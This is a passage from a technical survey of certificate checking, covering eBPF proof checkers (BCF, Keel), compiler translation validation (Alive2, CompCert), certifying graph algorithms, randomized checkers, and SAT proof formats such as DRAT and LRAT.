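BCF's checker is about 5,000 lines of C, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. It reads a proof from start to finish and confirms that each step correctly applies one of 50 rules. Sun argued that the checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier, because a person can understand each rule without knowing the others, and adding a rule does not break the existing ones.

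That independence makes review easier, but every rule still has to be right. These are proofs by contradiction, so a single false conclusion can be enough to "prove" a program safe. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalize the checker. One let certain steps through unchecked. Six were in rules that could draw wrong conclusions, sometimes because the rule was correct for ordinary integers but not for machine numbers that wrap around. Four came from failing to check what a step was applied to, and two were memory errors. Cai and colleagues confirmed that some of these bugs could lead Linux to accept an unsafe program.

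The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the genuine certificates for 361 of BCF's test files. One occurs in the proof for the 800-byte buffer, which is correct but was not fully checked by BCF's checker. Sun had tested the checker with valid proofs from cvc5, but such tests are little evidence of how a checker treats invalid ones. Sun had also run tools that look for memory errors during execution, and they had reported none.

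### A checker with its own proof

Cai and colleagues then wrote Keel, a replacement that reads the same certificates. They began with a version in Lean's own programming language and proved it sound. The proof uses the inductive invariant that every conclusion the checker has reached follows from the formula under test. This holds at the start, when there are no conclusions, and they proved that each of the 50 rules preserves it. So if the checker reaches a contradiction, that contradiction follows from the formula, which must be unsatisfiable.

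One of the 50 rules applies entries from a table of 164 algebraic identities, such as replacing x > y with y < x. Each entry has its own proof in Lean. When one of these proofs failed, it exposed the wrap-around bug in BCF. Cai and colleagues added 13 new entries, which took a median of 35 lines of Lean each and required no change to the rest of the checker.

Lean programs normally need supporting software that cannot run inside the Linux kernel, so Cai and colleagues also wrote a version in a small subset of C. They proved that the C version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does, never accesses memory incorrectly, and releases all the memory it uses, even if a request for more fails. The C code is about 6,600 lines, somewhat longer than BCF's checker, and the proof connecting it to the Lean version takes 52,398 lines. AI models (Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon) helped write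 the code and the proofs, and Lean checked every proof.

A hostile certificate can make even a sound checker run for hours or exhaust the computer's memory. Keel therefore starts with separate time and memory budgets, each proportional to the size of the input. It deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. A further 12,863 lines of proof establish that total time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of the input. The budgets could make Keel reject a valid certificate, but this did not happen in any tests, and tracking them added only about 2% to the checking time for the ten largest certificates.

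Cai and colleagues compared the two checkers on three sets of tests:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,588 compiled eBPF files | Linux accepted the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362 with either checker |
| 1,891 separate certificates | Both checkers accepted 1,522; Keel accepted 16 more valid ones |
| 64 million altered certificates | Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory |

Keel was also 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's checker inside the Linux kernel. Most certificates are so small that either checker takes 12 to 13 microseconds. For the largest 1.4%, Keel's median time was 55 microseconds, compared with 110 for BCF's checker, mainly because Keel stores each expression once and can compare two expressions by comparing their positions in a list. Keel uses slightly more memory.

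Keel's proof covers the checker, but the trusted base still includes the definitions of machine arithmetic and of the C subset, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. It also includes the whole eBPF verifier, which still approves most operations by itself and builds the formulas for the rest. Necula and Lee's scheme replaced a complicated analysis with a small checker, whereas BCF and Keel keep the analysis and add a checker to it. They therefore let Linux accept more safe programs but do nothing about bugs in the verifier.

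### Certificates for the whole program

Other researchers want to move more of the verifier's work out of the Linux kernel. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose certificates contain the invariants for the entire program. For a loop that reads a network packet, the certificate might include an invariant relating the current position to the end of the packet. The checker only has to confirm this invariant, without exploring the loop repeatedly. Early experiments suggest that this helps most with larger programs. The prototype handles only a subset of eBPF so far.

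Sun has suggested a similar extension of BCF, in which the producer would list the possible values at each point where paths meet and Linux would confirm the list in one pass. The list would resemble Java's stack maps, but with ranges instead of types. In *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (2025), Hamza and Zavalia use types that can also express conditions on values. A program outside the trusted base infers the types, and a small checker confirms them. In *VEP* (2025), the programmer writes annotations in the C source, and a special compiler carries them into the bytecode for checking.

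All these designs need a precise safety policy, which is hard to write for eBPF. Fink's prototype would need one that covers every instruction, every Linux function a program may call and every resource it may hold, and the policy would have to change whenever Linux does. Much of this policy now exists only as the verifier's code.

### What Linux has adopted

Linux does not appear to have merged any of these proof checkers by the end of November 2026. Sun posted the BCF patches as a request for comments on November 6, 2025, and limited the feature to privileged users. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), who maintains eBPF, replied eight days later with what he called "not a review yet". He noticed that many of the rejected test programs failed in similar ways, and asked what gaps the verifier had beyond the three in Sun's paper. If there are only a few common gaps, it may be simpler to fix the verifier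 than to add a proof system. Sun answered with more examples, including the one from Inspektor Gadget, and argued that small improvements to the verifier would not easily resolve them.

The eBPF changes for Linux 7.3, which Linus Torvalds merged on August 20, 2026, include new error messages that show which earlier branch or operation led to a program's rejection and suggest repairs. The developers noted that unclear messages had also been slowing down AI agents that write eBPF code. The summary of the changes in the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* does not mention a proof checker.

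## Checking what a compiler produced

The eBPF verifier receives compiled code without its source, so it can check that a program is safe but not that it matches the source. Compilers sometimes produce code that doesn't match. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that one version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

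There are three ways to gain trust in compiled code. Someone can prove once that the compiler always translates correctly, the compiler can supply a proof with each program it produces, or a separate tool can compare each output with its source. A proof of the compiler covers every future compilation, but somebody has to repair it whenever the compiler changes. Checking each output avoids that work, but it slows each compilation and sometimes fails to verify correct code.

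### A compiler that supplies proofs

*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a compiler that translates a safe subset of C into DEC Alpha machine code. Touchstone supplies a proof of type and memory safety with each program, in the same LF format as proof-carrying code.

In a loop that adds up the elements of an array, the language requires a check before each access that the index i is at least 0 and less than the array's length. The Touchstone compiler removes this check to save time, which is safe because the loop's condition already keeps i below the length, and i starts at 0 and only increases. But the machine code no longer shows why its memory accesses are safe, so Touchstone attaches a loop invariant that includes "i is at least 0". The remaining steps are the same as in proof-carrying code, but the prover needs no human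 help because it only has to prove facts that the compiler established when it removed the check.

Necula and Lee tested Touchstone on eight programs, including image filters and a sorting routine. On average, compiling took 72% of the total time, proving took 22%, and generating the formula and checking the proof took about 3% each. The proofs were 2.5 times as large as the machine code. The compiled programs ran about 10% faster than GCC's and 12% slower than those from DEC's compiler, although neither compiler checked array bounds. Touchstone had to leave some bounds checks in two of the programs, where the indexes came from stored data, and three others needed a one-line annotation from the programmer.

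As with earlier proof-carrying code, a program that computes the wrong answer can still pass the certifier. But most compiler bugs made at least one test program unsafe, and Necula and Lee encountered only one error during development that the certifier missed.

### A loop before and after optimization

Translation validation compares the meaning of a compiler's output with that of the source program. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced it in 1998 for a non-optimizing compiler that translated SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. Optimization makes the comparison harder because the two programs no longer match line by line.

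In the example below, the compiler computes a × b once, before the loop, because the product is the same in every iteration. Primes mark the variables of the optimized program.

```
Original                  Optimized
i = 0                     i' = 0
s = 0                     s' = 0
                          t' = a × b
while i < n:              while i' < n:
    s = s + a × b             s' = s' + t'
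    i = i + 1                 i' = i' + 1
return s                  return s'
```

The certificate is a simulation relation, which states how the variables of the two programs correspond at chosen points. Here one point is enough, the top of the loop, where i = i', s = s' and t' = a × b. The validator then has to establish a condition for each step:

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reaching the loop | The relation holds: 0 = 0, 0 = 0 and a × b = a × b |
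| Testing whether to continue | i < n exactly when i' < n |
| One pass | s + a × b = s' + t', i + 1 = i' + 1, and t' still equals a × b |
| Returning | s = s' |

For each of the last three rows, the validator assumes the relation and uses a solver to search for values that would make the condition false. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable" every time, the two programs return the same result however many passes they make.

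Suppose both loops also add 1 to a in each pass, but the compiler has moved the multiplication out anyway. The solver can find a = 1, b = 1 and t' = 1, which satisfy the relation. After one pass, a × b is 2 but t' is still 1, so the validator reports the error.

The relation works like an inductive invariant, except that it covers two programs at once. If it left out t' = a × b, the condition on s would fail and the validator would reject a correct optimization. However, no relation can make the validator accept an incorrect optimization.

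### Validating GCC without its help

The validator in Necula's *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000) read the code that GCC printed after each pass and inferred the relation between consecutive versions by comparing them. A compiler could write out this relation itself, but Necula wanted to leave GCC unchanged. The validator matched branches using clues such as the serial numbers that GCC keeps on instructions when it moves them, then simplified the resulting equations with rules of algebra. Its code was about as long as that of a typical GCC pass.

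Necula ran the validator while compiling GCC itself and the Linux kernel. For GCC, it failed to prove only 0.01% of the conditions for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions to keep the processor busy. It failed to prove 3.5% of the conditions for the pass that removes repeated computations. With some optimizations, about a tenth of the compiled functions produced a false alarm, and a person had to investigate each one. On a 100-line program that triggered a known bug in GCC's loop optimizer, the validator found the bug but also raised three false alarms. Validating a pass took about four times as long as running it.

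In Necula's example, GCC moves the read of a global variable g out of a loop that writes to an array. This is correct only if writing to the array never changes g. GCC assumes this, and the validator has to assume it too, although a write past the end of the array could change g.

### Refinement instead of equality

Under the C standard, an out-of-bounds write is undefined behavior, so the program may do anything afterwards. Signed integer overflow is also undefined. Compilers can therefore replace the test x + 1 > x with "true" when x is a signed integer. On a machine whose integers wrap around, the original test is false for the largest x, so the two versions differ. The change is still legitimate because the source had no defined meaning in that case.

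Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a validator for the LLVM compiler, checks refinement rather than equality, because requiring equality would raise many false alarms. The output refines the source if, for every input, the source allows everything the output may do. Undefined behavior allows anything, so the compiler may replace it with defined behavior but may not introduce it where the source had none.

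This matters even for the loop above. If n is 0, the original never multiplies a by b, but the optimized version does, and the product may overflow. LLVM gives an overflowing signed operation the value "poison", which is harmless unless the program later uses it in certain ways, such as to decide a branch. The optimized program never uses t' when n is 0, so the refinement holds. But division by zero is immediate undefined behavior in LLVM, so the compiler may not move a / b out of a loop that might not run.

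Alive2 translates both versions of a function into formulas and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any input violates refinement, rather than looking for a simulation relation. It copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and ignores executions that need more iterations, so a verdict of "correct" holds only up to that limit. When Lopes and colleagues tried it on 36 known LLVM bugs, it found 29. One of the bugs it missed appears only after about 65,000 iterations, and five involve functions that change a caller's local variables, which Alive2 treated as impossible.

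Running Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite led to reports of 47 new bugs, 28 of which developers had fixed by the time of publication. A typical error was to replace "if x then y, else false" with "x and y". The two agree on ordinary truth values, but if x is false and y is poison, the first gives false and the second gives poison. Different parts of LLVM had followed different rules for the instruction involved because its English specification was vague. Lopes and colleagues helped write eight corrections to that document.

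Lopes and colleagues designed Alive2 to avoid false alarms, so it often gives no verdict. When they compiled the database program SQLite, LLVM's passes made about 12,200 changes to functions. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on about 2,200, and most of the rest used features it did not support. The trusted base also includes the solver Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that caused wrong answers.

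Alive2 checks LLVM's intermediate code, which another million lines of C++ then turn into machine code. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) check this last stage for 64-bit ARM processors by translating the machine code back into intermediate code and running an extended Alive2. They found 45 new bugs. In one, the source replaced an element of a 16-byte vector, and an index above 15 should only have produced a poison value. The compiled code instead wrote a byte to memory outside the vector, which an attacker who controlled the index might have exploited.

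### Optimizations proposed by AI models

Alive2 also accepts any two files of LLVM code, whatever their source, so an AI model can produce the code instead of a compiler. LLM-Vectorizer, a system presented in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite loops so that they process several array elements at once. It tests the rewritten loops and then passes them to Alive2, which proved fewer than half of the loops in the system's benchmark correct. The rest may still be correct, because Alive2 can't prove every correct rewrite. Other systems use a model to shorten small pieces of code, and give the model Alive2's counterexample when a suggestion fails.

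The original code acts as the specification here, so nobody has to write one. AI-written GPU kernels, covered in a later section, are harder to validate.

### CompCert and its proved validators

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. A team led by Xavier Leroy has developed it since 2005. According to its main theorem, if CompCert compiles a program successfully and the program has no undefined behavior, the assembly code behaves as the source does. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert for safety software in nuclear plants.

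Some of CompCert's passes rely on unproved code, such as the register allocator, which decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers. Good allocations are hard to find, and the allocator uses fast heuristics that would be laborious to verify. Checking an allocation is much easier, so CompCert's developers proved the correctness of a validator instead of the allocator. The validator checks that each register an instruction reads holds the right variable. If it rejects an allocation, compilation stops with an error, which the theorem allows. The developers can also replace the heuristics without changing the proof.

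*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a CompCert variant for Kalray processors that uses a validator to check instruction scheduling. The validator runs the original and reordered code with symbols in place of numbers, and accepts the reordering if both versions give the same expressions. Unlike this validator, Alive2 and Necula's validator have not been proved correct, so their users must trust them.

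The theorem also depends on CompCert's formal definition of C and on the partly unproved code that reads the source file. CompCert once misapplied a scoping rule, confused two variables named t, and gave an array three bytes instead of four. The later passes then correctly compiled the misread program. Monniaux and Boulmé also report that Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the seL4 operating-system kernel, prefers to validate GCC's output. seL4 has proofs in Isabelle, and CompCert's definition of C may differ from the one they use, in which case the two sets of proofs could not be combined.

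### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid undefined behavior, so each has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. All 11 compilers they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

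Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's optimizations, where the other compilers had many. Six of CompCert's errors were in its unproved front-end code. For example, it compiled −1 <= (1 && x) to give 0, although the part in parentheses is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. Two more occurred because its description of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. By early 2011, the researchers had spent about six years of processor time on testing and could no longer make the development version produce wrong code.

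That comparison describes the compilers of 2011. A few years later, one of Csmith's creators ran a million new programs and found no errors in CompCert 2.0 and one in GCC. A second run of a million programs, with CompCert 2.1, found no errors in CompCert, GCC or LLVM's C compiler. Ordinary compilers had evidently improved on programs of this kind, but later discoveries in LLVM show that many bugs remained. Csmith's programs avoid undefined behavior, which was involved in many of the errors Alive2 found.

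### Threads and faulty source code

The methods above mostly treat a program as a single sequence of steps. Suppose a loop waits for another thread, a part of the program running at the same time, to set a shared flag. If the compiler moves the read of the flag out of the loop, nothing changes when the loop runs alone, but with the other thread present, the program may wait forever. A validator can detect this only if it models what other threads may do between any two steps. It must also allow a correct compiler to rule out some of the possible orderings of the threads' steps. For example, Berger and colleagues describe merging two uninterruptible blocks of code into one, which is a valid refinement because it only removes behaviors.

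A faithful translation does not fix errors in the source either. If a C program writes past the end of an array, CompCert's theorem does not apply to it, and Alive2 accepts almost any translation of that case. Touchstone's source language rules out such writes, but if a programmer adds up the wrong array, even a perfect compiler will produce code that adds up the wrong array.

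## Algorithms that return a witness with the answer

Even a perfect compiler doesn't catch a programmer's mistakes in implementing an algorithm. A certifying algorithm makes such mistakes visible by returning, for each input x, an answer y and a certificate w. A checker reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), which calls the certificate a witness, counts more than 100 of these algorithms, including ones for the usual problems in an introductory course.

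The extended Euclidean algorithm, which is more than 300 years old, returns a witness with its answer. Euclid's algorithm gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. It is easy to check that 18 divides both numbers, but harder to check that no larger number does. The extended version also returns 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

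### Two colors or an odd cycle

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that connect pairs of them. Suppose the task is to color every vertex red or green so that each edge connects a red vertex to a green one. The graph has the edges a–b, b–c, c–d, d–e, e–f and f–b.

The algorithm colors vertex a red. It then gives each uncolored neighbor of a colored vertex the opposite color, and records where the color came from. So b gets green from a; c and f get red from b; d gets green from c; and e gets green from f. A final pass over the edges finds that d–e joins two green vertices. The records lead back from d to c to b, and from e to f to b. These two paths and the edge d–e form the cycle b–c–d–e–f–b, which has five edges.

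The program answers "no" and returns this cycle. The checker confirms that the five edges belong to the graph, that they form a closed loop and that their number is odd. Colors would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of edges. Without the edge d–e, the program would answer "yes" and return the coloring, and the checker would look at each edge once.

To trust an accepted answer, a user only has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a two-coloring. The certificate format is also complete, because every graph without a two-coloring contains an odd cycle.

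### The faulty planarity test

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began the Library of Efficient Data types and Algorithms (LEDA) in 1989. Two years later it gained a planarity test, which decides whether a graph can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. The algorithm was well known and had been proven correct, and the implementation had passed tests on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They took several days to find the bug.

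The program already returned an embedding, a description of a drawing, when it answered "yes". It gave no evidence for a "no", so users had relied on the algorithm's reputation. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should supply evidence for every answer, and around 1995 they began rewriting LEDA to do so.

For "no", the evidence is a forbidden subgraph. By a theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski, every non-planar graph contains one of two small graphs, possibly with extra vertices along the edges. One is K5, five vertices that are all connected to each other, and the other is K3,3, in which each of three vertices has an edge to each of three others. To see that neither is planar, take Euler's formula for connected graphs drawn without crossings:

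vertices + faces = edges + 2

The faces are the regions of the drawing, including the one outside. K5 has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so a planar drawing of it would need 7 faces. Each face has at least three edges and each edge borders at most two faces, so 10 edges allow at most 6 faces. K3,3 has 6 vertices and 9 edges, so it would need 5 faces. It has no triangles because it is two-colorable, so each face has at least four edges, and 9 edges allow at most 4 faces.

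The checker can also use Euler's formula to confirm that a graph is planar. Checking a drawing for crossings quickly is awkward, so the certificate lists the edges around each vertex in order. The checker traces the face boundaries that these lists imply, counts them, and accepts if the formula holds.

LEDA's planarity module has about 900 lines of code, and its two checkers have 35 and 95. Producing the certificates makes the test between 2 and 10 times slower, according to McConnell and colleagues. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that by 2010, heavy use had revealed no error in any of LEDA's graph algorithms for several years. The rewriting may partly explain this, but an error could have stayed hidden only if a checker had missed it too.

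### Pairing ten people

A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, and finding the largest one is much harder than two-coloring. Suppose ten people want to play tennis in pairs, each with someone they know. There are three groups of three friends, plus Ann, who knows one person in each group. People in different groups don't know each other. A program returns four pairs and leaves two people without a partner.

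A fifth pair is impossible. Each group of three can contain only one pair, and any other pair must include Ann. The certificate expresses this argument by labeling Ann 1 and the three groups 2, 3 and 4. In general, every edge must either touch a vertex labeled 1 or connect two vertices with the same label of 2 or more. Such a labeling is called an odd-set cover. If nᵢ vertices have the label i, no matching can have more edges than

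n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here the bound is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that every graph has a labeling whose bound equals the size of the graph's largest matching, and gave an algorithm that finds both. The proof is difficult, but users don't need it to check the certificate. LEDA's matching program has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Most of LEDA's checkers for networks and matchings rest on linear-programming duality, which a later section explains.

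### Proving the checkers correct

Mehlhorn used to argue that people could trust the checkers because they were so simple. An attempt to verify some of them around 2000 failed. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) verified the checkers for connectivity, shortest paths and matchings. They used an automatic verifier for C to prove that each checker accepts exactly the certificates that meet a set of mathematical conditions. They then proved in Isabelle that these conditions imply a correct answer. Each accepted answer therefore has a formal proof of correctness, although nobody has verified the algorithm that found it.

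The work exposed a flaw in the matching checker, which never confirmed that the pairs it received were edges of the graph. The code that Abdulaziz and colleagues reprint only counts the pairs, so in the tennis example it would accept the same pair listed four times. The labels would still prove that five pairs are impossible, but the list would not prove that four are possible.

The conditions a checker tests can also be subtly wrong. For shortest distances from a starting point s, the checker confirms that s has distance 0, that no edge gives a shorter route to any vertex, and that every other vertex has an incoming edge whose length, added to the distance of the vertex it comes from, equals the claimed distance. These tests are enough if every edge has positive length, but they can fail when some edges have length 0. Suppose an edge of length 1 leads from s to u, and edges of length 0 run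 both ways between u and v. The false claim that u and v are at distance 0 passes all three tests, because the distance of each is justified only by the other. When zero lengths are allowed, the certificate needs an extra number for each vertex to rule out such circular support.

The proofs cover versions of the checkers rewritten in C, not LEDA's C++ code. The researchers estimated that verifying the matching program itself would take several person-years. By 2019 Abdulaziz and colleagues had largely finished an Isabelle proof of the underlying algorithm.

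### Checking without a certificate

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of checkers for programs that return only an answer. A checker makes random choices and may run the program again on other inputs. With high probability, the checker accepts if the program is correct on all inputs and rejects if the answer being checked is wrong.

They applied this to graph isomorphism, the question of whether renaming the vertices of one graph can turn it into another. Suppose a program reports that G and H are not isomorphic. The checker picks one of the two at random, randomly renames its vertices, and runs the program to compare the result with G. A correct program reports a match exactly when the checker picked G. If G and H are isomorphic, the renamed graph doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program's answer fits the choice only half the time. Twenty rounds reduce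 the chance of accepting the wrong answer to less than one in a million.

*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes a certificate format for graph (non)-isomorphism and a checker specification with a correctness proof in Isabelle. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan's approach allows complicated checkers and assumes they are correct.

Arithmetic has a much older check of this kind, "casting out nines", which al-Khwarizmi described in his book on algebra. It replaces each number by the sum of its digits, repeatedly, until one digit remains. Both of Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 reduce to 1, so their product must also reduce to 1, and it does. But the check would have missed the error if Cole had swapped two digits of the product. Comparing remainders after division by a random number from a large range, instead of by 9, catches any given error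 with high probability.

### Freivalds's test for matrix products

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds applied randomness to matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose a program claims that C is the product of A and B:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
```

The last entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Freivalds's test does not compute the product. It picks a random column x of zeros and ones, multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times x. If C is correct, the two always agree. Here there are four equally likely choices of x:

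| x | Bx | A(Bx) | Cx | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test catches the error half the time, and at least that often for matrices of any size. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. Whatever the other numbers in x are, changing the jth from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between A(Bx) and Cx in row i by the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. After k independent rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1/2^k. The producer must not learn x in advance, because someone who knew that x would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

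Each round multiplies a matrix by a column vector three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers for n-by-n matrices. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³. When n is 10,000, twenty rounds take 6 billion multiplications and the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

Faster methods have narrowed this gap. Volker Strassen reduced the cost of multiplying matrices to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the exponent was down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2, which would mean that multiplying, like checking, takes hardly more than n² operations. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presented the faster method that OpenAI published in October 2026. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof OpenAI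 published that November that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

The lower bound means that for large enough matrices, a fixed number of Freivalds's rounds always takes less work than multiplying. The advantage grows at least as fast as n^(1/4), which grows slowly and is only 10 when n is 10,000. In practice the advantage is larger, because ordinary software does not use the multiplication methods with the lowest exponents. The theorem also has a formal version in Lean for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply; the written proof also allows division.

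### Correcting a program that is usually right

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that random choices can sometimes repair an answer as well as check it. Their method works for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose a program P computes such a function on numbers that wrap around at some limit, and is wrong on 1% of inputs. The method finds f(x) by picking a random r and computing P(x + r) − P(r). Each of x + r and r is equally likely to be any input, so each call has a 1% chance of error, and the result is right at least 98% of the time. This holds even if P is always wrong on x. Repeating the calculation with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. But the method needs assurance that P is right on most inputs. Testing whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) for random x and y can show that P agrees with some linear function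 on most inputs, but not that this function is f.

### Problems without a simple certificate

In principle, every deterministic program that has a formal correctness proof can be made certifying. The certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run, and the checker verifies the proof and replays the run. McConnell and colleagues showed that this slows the program by at most a constant factor. But the checker has to repeat the computation, and people mostly want certificates when they have no correctness proof. Even so, the result surprised Mehlhorn, who wrote in lecture slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms* that he still believed the opposite should be true, but could prove the theorem for every formalization he tried.

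Simple certificates are harder to find. McConnell and colleagues knew of no simple certificate for a minimum cut, the set of edges with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. A flow between two given vertices can prove that no cut separating them has a smaller total weight. But the minimum cut may separate any two vertices, so this approach needs a flow from one vertex to each of the others, which makes the certificate long.

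Minimum cut has a very fast randomized algorithm that occasionally gives a wrong answer. If it could also return a certificate that a deterministic checker could verify just as quickly, rerunning it until the checker accepts would give an algorithm that is about as fast and never wrong. Designing such a certificate is therefore at least as hard as designing such an algorithm.

For some problems, computing a certificate takes longer than computing the answer. In 2010, the fastest certifying test of whether a graph stays connected after losing any two vertices took quadratic time, while ordinary tests took linear time. Researchers have since found a linear-time certifying test. For the loss of any three or more vertices, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* lists certificates as an open question. Flows can also certify these cases, but computing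 them takes longer.

Sometimes a fast check is provably impossible. A priority queue stores items and returns the smallest on request. If the queue reports that its smallest item is 7, a checker can record that every item still stored must be at least 7, then compare each item with that bound when it leaves. This adds little work, but it may reveal an error long after the queue made it. McConnell and colleagues proved that a checker that catches every error immediately needs, in the worst case, time per operation that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. The queue itself needs no more time than that, so the checker could do the queue's work instead of checking it.

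## Proofs from SAT and SMT solvers

When a SAT solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, the clauses it added during the search can serve as the certificate. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The solver gives trial values to some variables and works out what follows. If this leads to a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the values responsible, then tries again. The search ends when the solver derives the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true. The certificate is little more than the list of added clauses, in order, and the checker has to confirm each one.

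### Two clauses and their hints

The unsatisfiable formula from the first section has four clauses:

```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

A solver can refute the formula by adding two more clauses, "x" and the empty clause. To check a new clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and looks for a contradiction by unit propagation. It finds a clause in which every literal but one is false, makes the remaining literal true, and repeats. If all the literals of some clause become false, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause follows from the formula. This test is called reverse unit propagation (RUP).

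To check the clause "x", the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so the checker accepts "x" as clause 5. The empty clause has no literals to assume false, but clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and this makes clause 4 false. Without clause 5, the checker would have rejected the empty clause, because propagation cannot start when every clause has two undecided literals.

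DRAT, the most widely supported proof format, lists only the new clauses, so the checker has to search for the ones that propagate. A single step may need thousands of propagations. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced LRAT, which adds hints that name these clauses in the order of use. In both formats, 1 stands for x and 0 ends a list:

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
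|---|---|---|
| Add "x" | `1 0` | `5 1 0 1 2 0` |
| Add the empty clause | `0` | `6 0 5 3 4 0` |

The first LRAT line numbers the new clause 5, states it, and lists the hints 1 and 2. The checker confirms that clause 1 forces y and that clause 2 is then false. It does no search and rejects the proof if a hint doesn't work, so an untrusted program can add the hints. Both formats let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which keeps checking fast. Deletions need no check, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

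LRAT checkers are simple enough to verify formally, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote one in each of the proof assistants Coq (now Rocq) and ACL2. Even such simple programs are worth verifying, since Philipp found unverified checkers that accept purported proofs that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable. Verified checkers can also be fast. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, timed several checkers on a 276-megabyte certificate. The verified checker lrat_isa took 0.72 seconds of processor time and the unverified lrat-check took 2.77, though lrat_isa read a more compact binary version. Another verified checker, cake_lpr, took 8.26 seconds, but its proof extends to the machine code that runs.

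### Steps that discard solutions

The RUP test accepts only clauses that follow from the formula, but some solving techniques add clauses that don't. *The Science of Brute Force* gives the example "(x or y) and (x or not y)". This formula has two solutions, in which x is true and y is either true or false. Adding "not x or y" removes the solution in which y is false, but the formula is still satisfiable.

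DRAT and LRAT allow such a step if it passes the resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT) test. The producer picks one literal of the new clause as the pivot, here y. The checker finds every existing clause that contains the opposite literal, "not y". For each one, it removes "not y", joins the remaining literals to the new clause, and applies the RUP test to the result. In this example, the only such clause is "x or not y", and the result is "not x or y or x", which is always true.

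This preserves satisfiability because any solution of the old formula that violates the new clause can be turned into a solution of both by changing the pivot to true. The new clause then holds, and the change can only break old clauses that contain the opposite literal. For each of these, the original solution satisfied the joined clause while making every literal of the new clause false, so it must have satisfied some other literal of the old clause. That literal hasn't changed, so the old clause still holds.

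If a formula has a solution before a RAT step, it still has one afterwards, though perhaps a different one. So a proof that ends with the empty clause shows that the original formula was unsatisfiable. RAT steps also let a solver introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for an expression such as "a and b", which can greatly shorten a proof.

### What the competitions require

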